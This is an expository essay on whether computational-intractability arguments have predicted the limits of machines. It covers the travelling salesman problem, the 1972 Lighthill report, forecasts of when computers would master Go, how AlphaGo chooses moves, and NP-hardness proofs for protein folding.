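# Combinatorial Intractability Arguments and the Limits of Machine Capability: A Track Record

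## What is an intractability argument, and what would count as a correct prediction?

An intractability argument is an argument that machines' abilities will be limited because solving some problem exactly, or in every case, takes too much computation. A typical example is that chess has more possible games than any computer could examine, so computers will not beat the best players. People have made such arguments about chess, Go, human language, protein folding, weather forecasting, the design of materials and mathematical proof. In debates about AI risk, some writers argue that the same computational demands set a capability ceiling, an upper bound on what any AI system could do, whatever its design. Most of the vocabulary comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

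### Large spaces and hard problems

The state space of a problem is the set of all configurations it can be in, such as all legal positions on a board. State spaces tend to grow exponentially because each added piece or step multiplies the number of configurations. If a player has b moves available at every turn, a game of d turns can unfold in bᵈ ways. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) takes b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, which gives roughly 10¹²³ lines of play. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for skipping moves that cannot change the result, reduces this to about 10⁶¹ at best. Although that is still far too many to search, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

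A large number of possible solutions does not by itself make a problem hard. Twenty numbered cards can lie in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, yet anyone can sort them with fewer than a hundred comparisons. Complexity theorists ask how fast the work grows with the size of the input under the best possible method. The class P contains the problems that some method solves in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ grow much faster. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, and finding one for a single such problem would give polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. Most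 researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

Hardness in this sense usually concerns the worst case, the most difficult input of each size. The average case is the expected running time on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and it can be far lower. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, on Gwern Branwen's website, gives the example of Quicksort, which needs about n² steps to sort an unlucky list of n items but is still usually faster than sorting methods with better worst-case guarantees. In practice, users face an instance distribution, meaning the inputs that actually occur and their frequencies. Satisfiability, for example, is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether yes/no variables can be set so that every condition holds. The same essay cites a planning program that solved an instance with 1.46 million variables and 141 million conditions.

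A user may also not need an exact solution. An approximate one comes close to the best, sometimes with a guarantee of how close.

### The travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once, given the distances between them. Once the starting city is fixed, the others can follow in (n − 1)! orders. This counts each loop twice, once per direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 tours. That gives 181,440 tours for ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need nearly two years to check every tour of twenty cities. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that a closely related problem is as hard as any problem in NP, which implies that the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard.

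The Washington Post once wrote that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, a line that William Cook and his team quote in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The figure is about right for checking tours one by one, at some 800 million a second, but it badly overstates the time needed to solve the problem. In 1962, Michael Held and Karp published a method that solves every input in roughly n²2ⁿ steps. For 22 cities that is about two billion steps, which take seconds. *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem* (Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson, 1954) had already identified the shortest of some 6 × 10⁶⁰ tours through 49 American cities, with a proof short enough to check by hand.

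They did it without listing tours. Their cutting-plane method gives every link between two cities a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link and fractions are allowed. The numbers on the links at each city must sum to two, because a tour enters and leaves each city once. Finding the assignment with the smallest total length, where each link's length is multiplied by its number, is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. Every tour obeys these rules, so no tour can be shorter than that minimum, which is therefore a lower bound. The assignment will usually contain fractions or separate loops. The method then adds a rule that all tours obey and the current assignment breaks, solves again, and the bound rises. When progress stalls, the program uses branch and bound, which splits the tours into two groups, say those that use a certain link and those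 that don't, and repeats the process on each. Once the bound equals the length of a tour already found, that tour is optimal.

*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes the same approach on a very large case. The "cities" came from a chip application at Bell Laboratories, and the computation ran in 2005 and 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. A set of 18,312 inequalities put the lower bound within 963 units of the best known tour, whose length was 142,382,641, and branching closed the gap. The full computation took more than 136 years of processor time. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* now lists an optimal tour for a larger case, with 119,614 stars.

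None of this contradicts the NP-hardness theorem, which implies only that some inputs will be very hard, and only if P and NP differ. Size is a poor guide to which inputs those are. Cook's group used roughly 250 years of processor time on the problem of 49,687 British pubs, solved in 2018, but only about 44 years on the 81,998 Korean bars, solved in 2025. They had changed their methods in between, and in the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* they ask whether they were just lucky with this instance. The Korean problem has about 2 × 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁸ tours. Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program found the best one about a day after he received the data, and most of the next three months went to proving that no shorter tour exists. Someone who only wanted a good route could have stopped on the second day. No one has an optimal tour of 1.3 billion stars, but the University of Waterloo group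 has one that is at most 0.38% longer than the optimum.

### The steps of the inference, and four ways to support it

Written out, an intractability argument goes like this:

1. The formal problem is hard.
2. The real task is that formal problem.
3. The machine must solve it exactly, and for every input.
4. So the machine will fail.

(*Complexity no Bar to AI* describes a longer version, which infers that AI as a whole would have modest consequences because an AI could solve only problems of modest size.) The formal problem behind planning delivery routes is hard, and the real task is close to it. The argument fails because no delivery company faces every possible input, and few care whether a route is a fraction of a percent worse than the best possible one.

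People support the conclusion in four ways, which put the strain in different places.

The simplest intractability argument counts possibilities. It is also the weakest, because a large count shows that a problem is hard only if the machine has to go through the possibilities one at a time. The sorted cards and the 49 cities both involve many possibilities, but neither problem requires checking them all. So counting alone does not establish the argument's first claim, that the formal problem is hard.

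A hardness proof repairs that, but the argument then depends on the assumption that a machine must answer every input exactly. For example, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, and itself in NP) to decide whether a tiny network with two hidden units and one output can fit a given set of labelled examples. The theorem is still true, yet engineers now train networks with billions of weights. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar explain that the result is a worst-case statement and does not imply that every training problem met in practice is hard.

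Other arguments start from the amount of computation needed for an exact simulation, which means computing a system's behaviour by solving its governing equations to a set accuracy. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, observed that computational chemistry is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Even its fastest and crudest methods need work that grows with the square of the problem size, and the work needed to model quantum systems grows exponentially. This argument again depends on exactness, but also on the claim that the real task is to solve the equations. A chemist may only want to know whether a compound is stable, and a learned approximation, a model fitted to data that returns good answers without guarantees, might provide that answer without solving the equations.

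Sensitivity to starting conditions is a different sort of obstacle, because it hardly depends on how much computation is available. In an unstable system, small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is no better than the long-run average, and the time this takes is called the predictability limit. Suppose errors double every T days. Halving the initial error then adds T days of useful forecast, and cutting it a thousandfold adds only about 10T. Approximation can't recover information missing from the measurements, so accepting an inexact answer doesn't help much. If the argument fails, it must be because the claimed growth rate is wrong or because the real task doesn't require forecasting the system's precise state past the limit. The task might instead be control, as in Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture John von Neumann gave around 1950: "All processes that are unstable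 we shall control."

An intractability argument can also prove too much. If the size of the game tree prevented machines from playing good chess, it should have prevented people too, since human brains are also finite. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that the same essay reproduces, says that to outdo us, machines would need imperfect heuristics (rules of thumb that steer a search) that are better than our own imperfect ones, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems.

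### The Lighthill report

The most influential early use of the argument came from outside AI. Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill for an independent view of the field. Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge, spent two months studying the subject. His survey is dated July 1972, and the Council published it the following year with a reply by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and three shorter comments. The collection is cited here as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*.

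Lighthill approved, with reservations, of work on advanced automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He thought much less of the general research meant to connect them, which he labelled "building robots". Speaking as a mathematician, he named one general cause of the field's disappointments, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He meant that the number of ways to group the elements of a knowledge base grows explosively as the base gets larger. He saw this in automated theorem proving, where it rapidly cancelled out any gain from faster computers, and in speech recognition, where learning looked feasible only for a vocabulary about as small as the ten digits. He admired Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could hold a slow conversation about coloured blocks on a table top, but he expected the explosion to resist "violently" any extension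 of its methods to a much wider subject.

This is a counting argument. Lighthill invoked no hardness theorem (Karp's was brand new).

Lighthill also knew the usual way around the combinatorial explosion. He wrote that programs succeeded when they stored a great deal of human experience as heuristics. A chess program, for example, looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had devised from their own knowledge of the game. Lighthill saw this as a problem because the intelligence in such a program belonged to the people who wrote it.

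Sutherland considered the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against basic research in AI, but said everybody in the field already knew that n alternatives at each of r steps give nʳ paths. He thought AI would be "a dull subject indeed" if machines could become intelligent by searching through them all, and that it didn't matter scientifically who supplied the heuristics. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with very large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied similarly in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning and that "heuristic" ordinarily means a device for reducing it, but conceded that some of them had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.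 The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham mostly sided with Lighthill. He agreed that natural language was a prime example of the explosion, but pointed out that at least one general theorem about heuristic search already existed, and doubted that there were many more to find.

Both sides accepted the combinatorial explosion and agreed that heuristics reduce it. They disagreed about whether a machine could ever acquire its heuristics for itself, and Sutherland admitted that no solution to this was in sight. The open question in 1972 was therefore about learning, and counting groupings of a knowledge base could not answer it.

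According to an introduction to the archived *Lighthill Report*, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. It is doubtful how much of this loss was due to the combinatorial argument. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long principle that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems, and shows that the Council had given Lighthill, its independent reviewer, guidance before he began.

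### Scoring a prediction

Judging an intractability argument by its record requires knowing who predicted what and when, what performance would refute the prediction, and what happened afterward. A deadline helps a great deal, because a prediction without one can never be fully confirmed, though it can still be refuted.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | What would refute it | What happened |
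|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill, 1972 | No highly general system that learns over a large knowledge base | 2000 | Such a system before then | None appeared |
| Scientists who wrote to Lighthill, 1972 | Machine intelligence above the human level may be possible | 2000 | No such machine by then | None appeared |
| Lighthill, 1972 | Poor prospects for machine translation versatile enough to sell | None | A commercially useful general translator | Such translators are in everyday use |
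| Meyer, 2018 | More and more of the best players will beat chess programs | None | Programs keep their lead | Programs kept their lead |

Lighthill presented the first of these as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work, but he clearly endorsed it, and it was correct. His explanation for it held up less well. The number of ways to group the elements of a large knowledge base is as enormous now as it was in 1972, yet machines now learn from very large bodies of knowledge. The methods and computers of Lighthill's time could not handle the combinatorial explosion, which was a good reason for pessimism about the next decade or two, but not about machines in general.

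*A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (Meyer, 2018) is a cleaner test because it defends Lighthill and derives its chess forecast directly from the combinatorial explosion. The evidence was already against that forecast when the paper appeared. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the chess program Komodo's 2016 rating of 3358 with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, and calculates that the program could expect about 94% of the points.

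Hardness theorems need separate treatment because they were not stated as forecasts. Karp did not predict when lorries would follow near-optimal routes, nor did Blum and Rivest predict when people would be able to train a useful network. Other people read such results as forecasts later, sometimes much later. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar connect several theorems to the periods of lost funding known as AI winters, but say that the theorems did not cause them by themselves. If a machine later does well at a task with a hardness proof, the proof still holds. The machine's success refutes the claim that the task required exact answers to every input, and that claim counts as a failed prediction only if somebody made it at the time.

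## Did the number of positions predict when machines would master Go?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, the best Go programs still lost to decent amateurs. People often blamed the size of the game, and some expected machines to take many decades to catch up. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

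### How big the game is

One measure of a game's size is the number of lines of play, bᵈ, where b is the number of moves available per turn and d is the number of turns in a game. For chess, this is about 10¹²³. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives b as about 250 and d as about 150 for Go, citing *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994). Since 150 × log₁₀ 250 is about 360, Go has roughly 10³⁶⁰ lines of play.

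These figures are based on typical games and don't count every legal game. Robert Jasiek objected in *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, that 250¹⁵⁰ is far too low. Games of 450 moves would already give 250⁴⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁷⁹. His upper bound is 361 raised to the power of the number of legal positions.

The number of positions, or state space, is the other measure. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷² arrangements. An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones borders an empty point, according to *Counting Go* (2006), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. About 1.2% of arrangements are legal. The Chess Programming Wiki dates the exact total, about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, to 20 January 2016, eight days before the AlphaGo paper came out.

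*Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) counts the positions without listing them. It uses dynamic programming, which builds up the board piece by piece and stores only the information needed along the edge of the finished part. For a board of m by n points, the method takes time proportional to m³n²λᵐ, with λ below 5.4. On the full board, that is around 10²⁰ steps, leaving out a constant factor, to count about 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

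### Why Deep Blue's method did not carry over

Deep Blue did not search chess to the end either. Feng-hsiung Hsu, its chief engineer, described the method in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). The machine examined about 200 million positions a second, typically looking 12 plies ahead in every line (a ply is one move by one player) and 40 or more in selected lines. It scored the positions it reached with a formula that added up the values of the pieces, such as one for a pawn and three for a knight, and adjusted for other factors that grandmasters had helped to choose. Hsu thought this formula was probably no better than a middling amateur at judging a single position, but the depth of the search made up for that. In brute-force chess programs, each extra ply added 200 to 300 rating points, enough to win about four games in five against the shallower version.

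Searching ahead took much more computation in Go than in chess. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) compared searches 14 plies deep, using 200 moves per turn for Go. Alpha-beta pruning cuts the number of positions to about its square root, which leaves some 35⁷ (64 billion) in chess, at about 35 moves per turn, and 200⁷ (about 10¹⁶) in Go. At Deep Blue's speed, the chess search takes about five minutes and the Go search well over a year.

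Faster computers could have closed that gap eventually, but there was also no good formula for evaluating the positions at the end of the search. All stones are alike, and a stone counts only if its group is alive, meaning that the opponent can't capture it. Hsu estimated that determining whether one group is alive might require searching between 1,000 and a million positions. A typical game can have more than ten such groups at once, each affecting its neighbours, so searching ten together could involve a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰, positions. A later article quoted by Slashdot readers likewise reported that Go programs had trouble evaluating positions correctly, as well as quickly.

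Starting in 2006, programmers used Monte Carlo tree search to evaluate Go positions without a formula. The method plays many quick games from a position to the end and averages the results, steering later games toward moves that have done well. This brought the best programs up to strong amateur level, although the number of possible positions had not changed.

### The forecasts

The best-known forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go enthusiast. He told The New York Times in July 1997, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and added that it might take even longer. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat any existing program after a few months of practice. The argument from the number of positions appeared elsewhere in the article. Machines took less than 19 years, so the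 forecast was bad even with the hedge "may", because it was off by a factor of five. The reporter recalled the forecast after the Lee match, in a piece that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, told the same newspaper that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". His claim has held up fairly well, because no exhaustive search has ever beaten a top player. He instead encoded human knowledge by hand, and his program recognised some 1,100 patterns and about 200 strategic ideas, but that approach stalled at amateur level.

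Hsu disagreed with Fotland about brute force, and in 2007 he forecast a champion-level machine within ten years. Of these forecasters, only he worked out a date from the size of the search. He expected better pruning to cut the tree, the program to reuse its answers about which groups were alive, and faster chips to supply up to a million times Deep Blue's speed. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. AlphaGo met the deadline with more than a year to spare, but it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, whereas Hsu had expected a winning machine to examine far more.

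In 2014, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone, which pioneered Monte Carlo tree search, beat a professional with a head start of four stones. Coulom said soon afterward that a win without a handicap was maybe ten years away, but that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap about a year and a half later. Coulom's estimate was much too cautious, but he extrapolated it from how well programs played, not from the number of positions.

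In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues write that people had thought a computer win over a professional Go player was "at least a decade away". They cite three works for this, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. AlphaGo's win came more than a decade after the first two, so only the 2014 forecast could have been wrong.

Surveys don't help much. Katja Grace and colleagues ran a large survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016, but it came after the Lee match. They also asked about a harder feat, beating the best players after training on only as many games as a person plays in a lifetime.

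### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A program can shrink the search tree by stopping early and estimating who is winning, which reduces the depth, or by considering only plausible moves, which reduces the breadth. AlphaGo learned to do both with neural networks.

The policy network takes a board position and returns a probability for every legal move. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network to win games rather than imitate people, by having it play against older versions of itself. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

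The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on new positions. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on a single position from each, which made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network and took 15,000 times less computation.

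Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the largest value of

Q + cP/(1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this move, P is the probability from the policy network, N counts how often simulations have taken the move before, and c is the same for every move in the position. Suppose two moves have the same Q, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02. The program will try the first about 20 times before it tries the second, because 0.40/20 = 0.02. If simulations of the first move start to go badly, its Q falls and the program tries the second sooner. Most of the 250 or so legal moves are never tried much.

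When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the program scores it as (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one fast game played to the end from there. An even mix, λ = 0.5, worked best. The program then uses the score to update the average value Q and visit count N of every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often.

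A single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016 and won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. It beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

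AlphaGo evaluated far fewer positions than Deep Blue, but counting positions exaggerates how much work it saved. Silver and colleagues note that evaluating AlphaGo's networks takes several orders of magnitude more computation than a traditional scoring formula.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo had learned from human experts, so a sceptic could still have made Lighthill's complaint about chess programs, that the intelligence belonged to people. DeepMind removed the basis for that objection in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random play and knew only the rules. A single network produced both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. The program used tree search to choose its moves, then trained the network to match the search's choices and predict the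 games' results. The improved network made the next round of search stronger.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, so at around 200 moves a game it could have evaluated at most about 1.6 × 10¹² positions, roughly one in 10¹⁵⁸ of the legal ones. A program that stored a separate answer for each position would have learned almost nothing from that. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) contrasts the network with such a look-up table and explains that a network can generalise to positions outside its training.

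Search still mattered a great deal. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. Its network alone, playing the most probable move without search, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

The next program, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Some chess programmers objected to the match conditions, which included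 a fixed minute per move and little memory for Stockfish. AlphaZero's training also required a lot of computation, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

### Does size predict the date?

Up to 2016, the number of positions in a game seemed a reasonable guide to when machines would master it. Irpan (2016) ranks checkers, backgammon, chess and Go by number of positions and finds that machines mastered them in roughly that order. The pattern is less clear when more games are included.

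| Game | Approximate size | Year a program beat or matched the best players |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit poker | 10¹⁷ states | 2008 |
| Checkers | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ positions | 1994 |
| Backgammon | 10²⁰ positions | 1990s |
| Chess | 10⁴³ positions, 10¹²³ lines of play | 1997 |
| Shogi | 10⁷¹ positions, 10²²⁶ lines of play | 2017 |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 10¹⁶¹ decision points | 2017 |
| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ positions, 10³⁶⁰ lines of play | 2016 |
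| Stratego | 10⁵³⁵ points in the game tree | 2025 |

The dates are only a rough guide to when machines mastered each game. *Chinook* (Propp, 1997) describes the preparations for the August 1994 checkers match, which the program Chinook won only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws. Shogi programs were probably good enough to beat a reigning title-holder a few years before one did. The games' sizes are also counts of different things, so small differences between them mean little.

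Limit poker, in which the rules fix the size of bets, is the clearest exception. It has fewer states than checkers, yet a program first beat a team of strong professionals 14 years after Chinook's match. Poker is difficult for programs because players can't see each other's cards. The value of a hand depends on what the opponent believes about it, so a program can't simply search forward from the current position as it would in chess. Quanta Magazine reports that in the no-limit form, the program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play in January 2017.

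Stratego is a war game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, so it combines hidden information with a huge game tree. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 but did not surpass the best players. In November 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program far above human level. Machines did master the largest game on the list last, although training this program cost only a few thousand dollars.

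The number of positions in a game is a poor predictor of how many years separated machines' mastery of one game from their mastery of another. Chess has more than 20 orders of magnitude more positions than checkers, but machines mastered it only three years later. Shogi has about 100 orders of magnitude fewer positions than Go, but machines mastered both at about the same time. AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi and Go, so its training times can be compared. It overtook the champion chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, the champion shogi program, Elmo, after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight. Shogi took half as long as chess despite having more positions, though Elmo may have been further from perfect play than Stockfish was.

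Even the rough ordering could have another cause, since researchers concentrated on chess before they had much hope of progress in Go. Some games with a huge number of positions are also easy to play perfectly. Irpan's counterexample is the subtraction game, in which players take turns removing one, two or three rocks from a pile, and whoever takes the last rock wins. The winning method is to leave a multiple of four after every turn. A pile of 10²⁰⁰ rocks gives the game more states than Go, but the same method works.

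### What size still rules out

The number of positions is a much better guide to whether anyone can solve a game, meaning prove the result of perfect play. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers in 2007, 13 years after Chinook took the title, by proving that perfect play leads to a draw. Full-board Go remains unsolved. Cai (2017), in *Alphago and solving Go*, asked a mailing list of Go programmers about it. Álvaro Begué replied that the closest anyone had come was the 5 by 5 board. Even perfect alpha-beta pruning would leave about 10¹⁸⁰ lines to check on the full board.

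J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that under one common set of rules, perfect play on an n by n Go board takes exponential time as n grows. The proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but it doesn't rule out a program that plays better than people on a board of one particular size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses chess and Go to make this point against the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who had argued that provably hard problems would always leave work for human mathematicians.

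Superhuman Go programs can be far from perfect. AlphaGo Zero won 100 straight games against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, and later work found errors in superhuman programs that even amateurs can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned largely through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

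The attacking program beat KataGo without playing Go well in general. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the stones can no longer be saved. Other strong programs had the same weakness, though the attack was less reliable against them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

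These rings are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo can have an excellent average record and still do terribly against an opponent who can choose the positions. KataGo's developers tried to fix this by adding examples of the attack to the training data. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), along with repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

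## Did hardness proofs predict the limits of protein structure prediction?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, drawn from 20 kinds. Most chains fold into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, from DNA, but measuring its shape by experiment can take months or years. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence. For decades people cited it as an example of an intractable problem, first because of the number of possible shapes and later because computer scientists had proved simplified versions of it NP-hard. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many test proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them.

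### Levinthal's paradox

In the usual version of the calculation, each of the 100 links in a chain can take three positions, which gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. A protein that tried 10¹³ shapes a second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all. Real proteins often fold within seconds. Biochemists call this contrast Levinthal's paradox, after the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal.

These numbers appear in Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), *Levinthal's paradox*. Levinthal himself, in a lecture published as *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), gave 10³⁰⁰ configurations for a protein of 150 amino acids and estimated that a protein could try at most about 10⁸ of them before it finished folding. The count depends heavily on how many positions one allows for each amino acid. Encyclopedia.pub gives a range from two to 100, which puts the search time between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁸⁰ years. Even the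 low end is roughly the age of the universe, so the conclusion holds across the whole range.

Levinthal drew a conclusion about proteins, not computers. He took the number of possible shapes as evidence that proteins do not search them at random, and suggested that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures that guide the rest. He also doubted that the final shape had to be the most stable one possible, and thought a protein might settle into the first shape stable enough to last.

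Zwanzig and colleagues worked out how little guidance a protein would need. In their model each link is either correct or incorrect, with two ways of being incorrect, and an incorrect link costs some extra energy U. The average time to get all N links right is about

(1 + K)ᴺ / (Nk₀), with K = 2e^(−U/kT).

Here k₀ is the rate at which a correct link becomes incorrect, and kT is the typical energy of random heat motion. If incorrect links carry no energy penalty, K is 2 and the numerator is 3¹⁰⁰, as in a blind search. If the penalty is 2kT per incorrect link, a modest amount in chemistry, K falls to 0.27 and the numerator to 1.27¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. The protein then folds in about a second.

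This removes the paradox for their model, but the links in the model settle independently. A computer could easily predict the final shape of such a protein by choosing the best position for each link separately. In real proteins, amino acids far apart along the chain end up touching, so the best position for one depends on many others. The computational difficulty comes from this dependence, and a calculation with independent links can't show whether anyone can get around it.

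### What the hardness proofs established

By 1990 many researchers had inferred from the number of shapes a protein could take that no efficient prediction method existed. Ngo and Marks (1991), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, called this inference "fallacious". They pointed out that finding a route that follows every street in a town exactly once is easy, while finding one that visits every junction exactly once and returns to the start is NP-complete, though both problems have exponentially many candidate solutions. They wanted a proof that prediction was hard instead of a count of shapes, and several groups published such proofs over the next few years.

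The proofs treat folding as the problem of finding a protein's shape with the lowest free energy, roughly its most stable shape, and concern how hard that problem is. They assume that this is the protein's natural shape. In *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem*, Unger and Moult (1993) placed each amino acid in its own cell of a three-dimensional grid, with consecutive amino acids in touching cells. Each pair of amino acids contributes a value set by their types, multiplied by a function of the distance between them, and the energy is the sum over all pairs.

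Unger and Moult then showed that a program that could always find the lowest-energy fold could also solve an NP-complete problem. The problem is to arrange n items in a row so that items with strong connections lie close together. Unger and Moult turned the items into amino acids and inserted 3n + 2 inert ones between each item and the next, which gave the chain enough slack to put the items in any order. They chose the distance function so that moving an item off a straight line raised the energy too much. The items in the lowest-energy fold therefore lie in a line, in the order that solves the original problem.

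In *Complexity of Protein Folding*, Fraenkel (1993) proved a similar result for charged particles on a grid, and Ngo and Marks proved one for idealised carbon chains. A sceptic could object that these models gave the mathematicians too much freedom. Unger and Moult, for instance, could invent as many types of amino acid as they needed and set the force between each pair.

Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998), answered that objection by using a model that biophysicists had already studied. Ken Dill's hydrophobic-polar model has only two types of amino acid, hydrophobic (H) and polar (P). The chain lies on a square grid, and each pair of H's that touch without being neighbours in the chain lowers the energy by one. The smallest interesting case is the chain HPPH, illustrated in the blog post *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* Once the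 first link is in place, each of the other two can go straight, left or right, which makes nine shapes. In two of these, which are mirror images, the ends touch and the energy is −1. In the other seven it is 0. Trying every shape is feasible up to about 30 units. For chains of any length, Crescenzi and colleagues proved the folding problem NP-complete, and Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton independently proved the same for a cubic grid.

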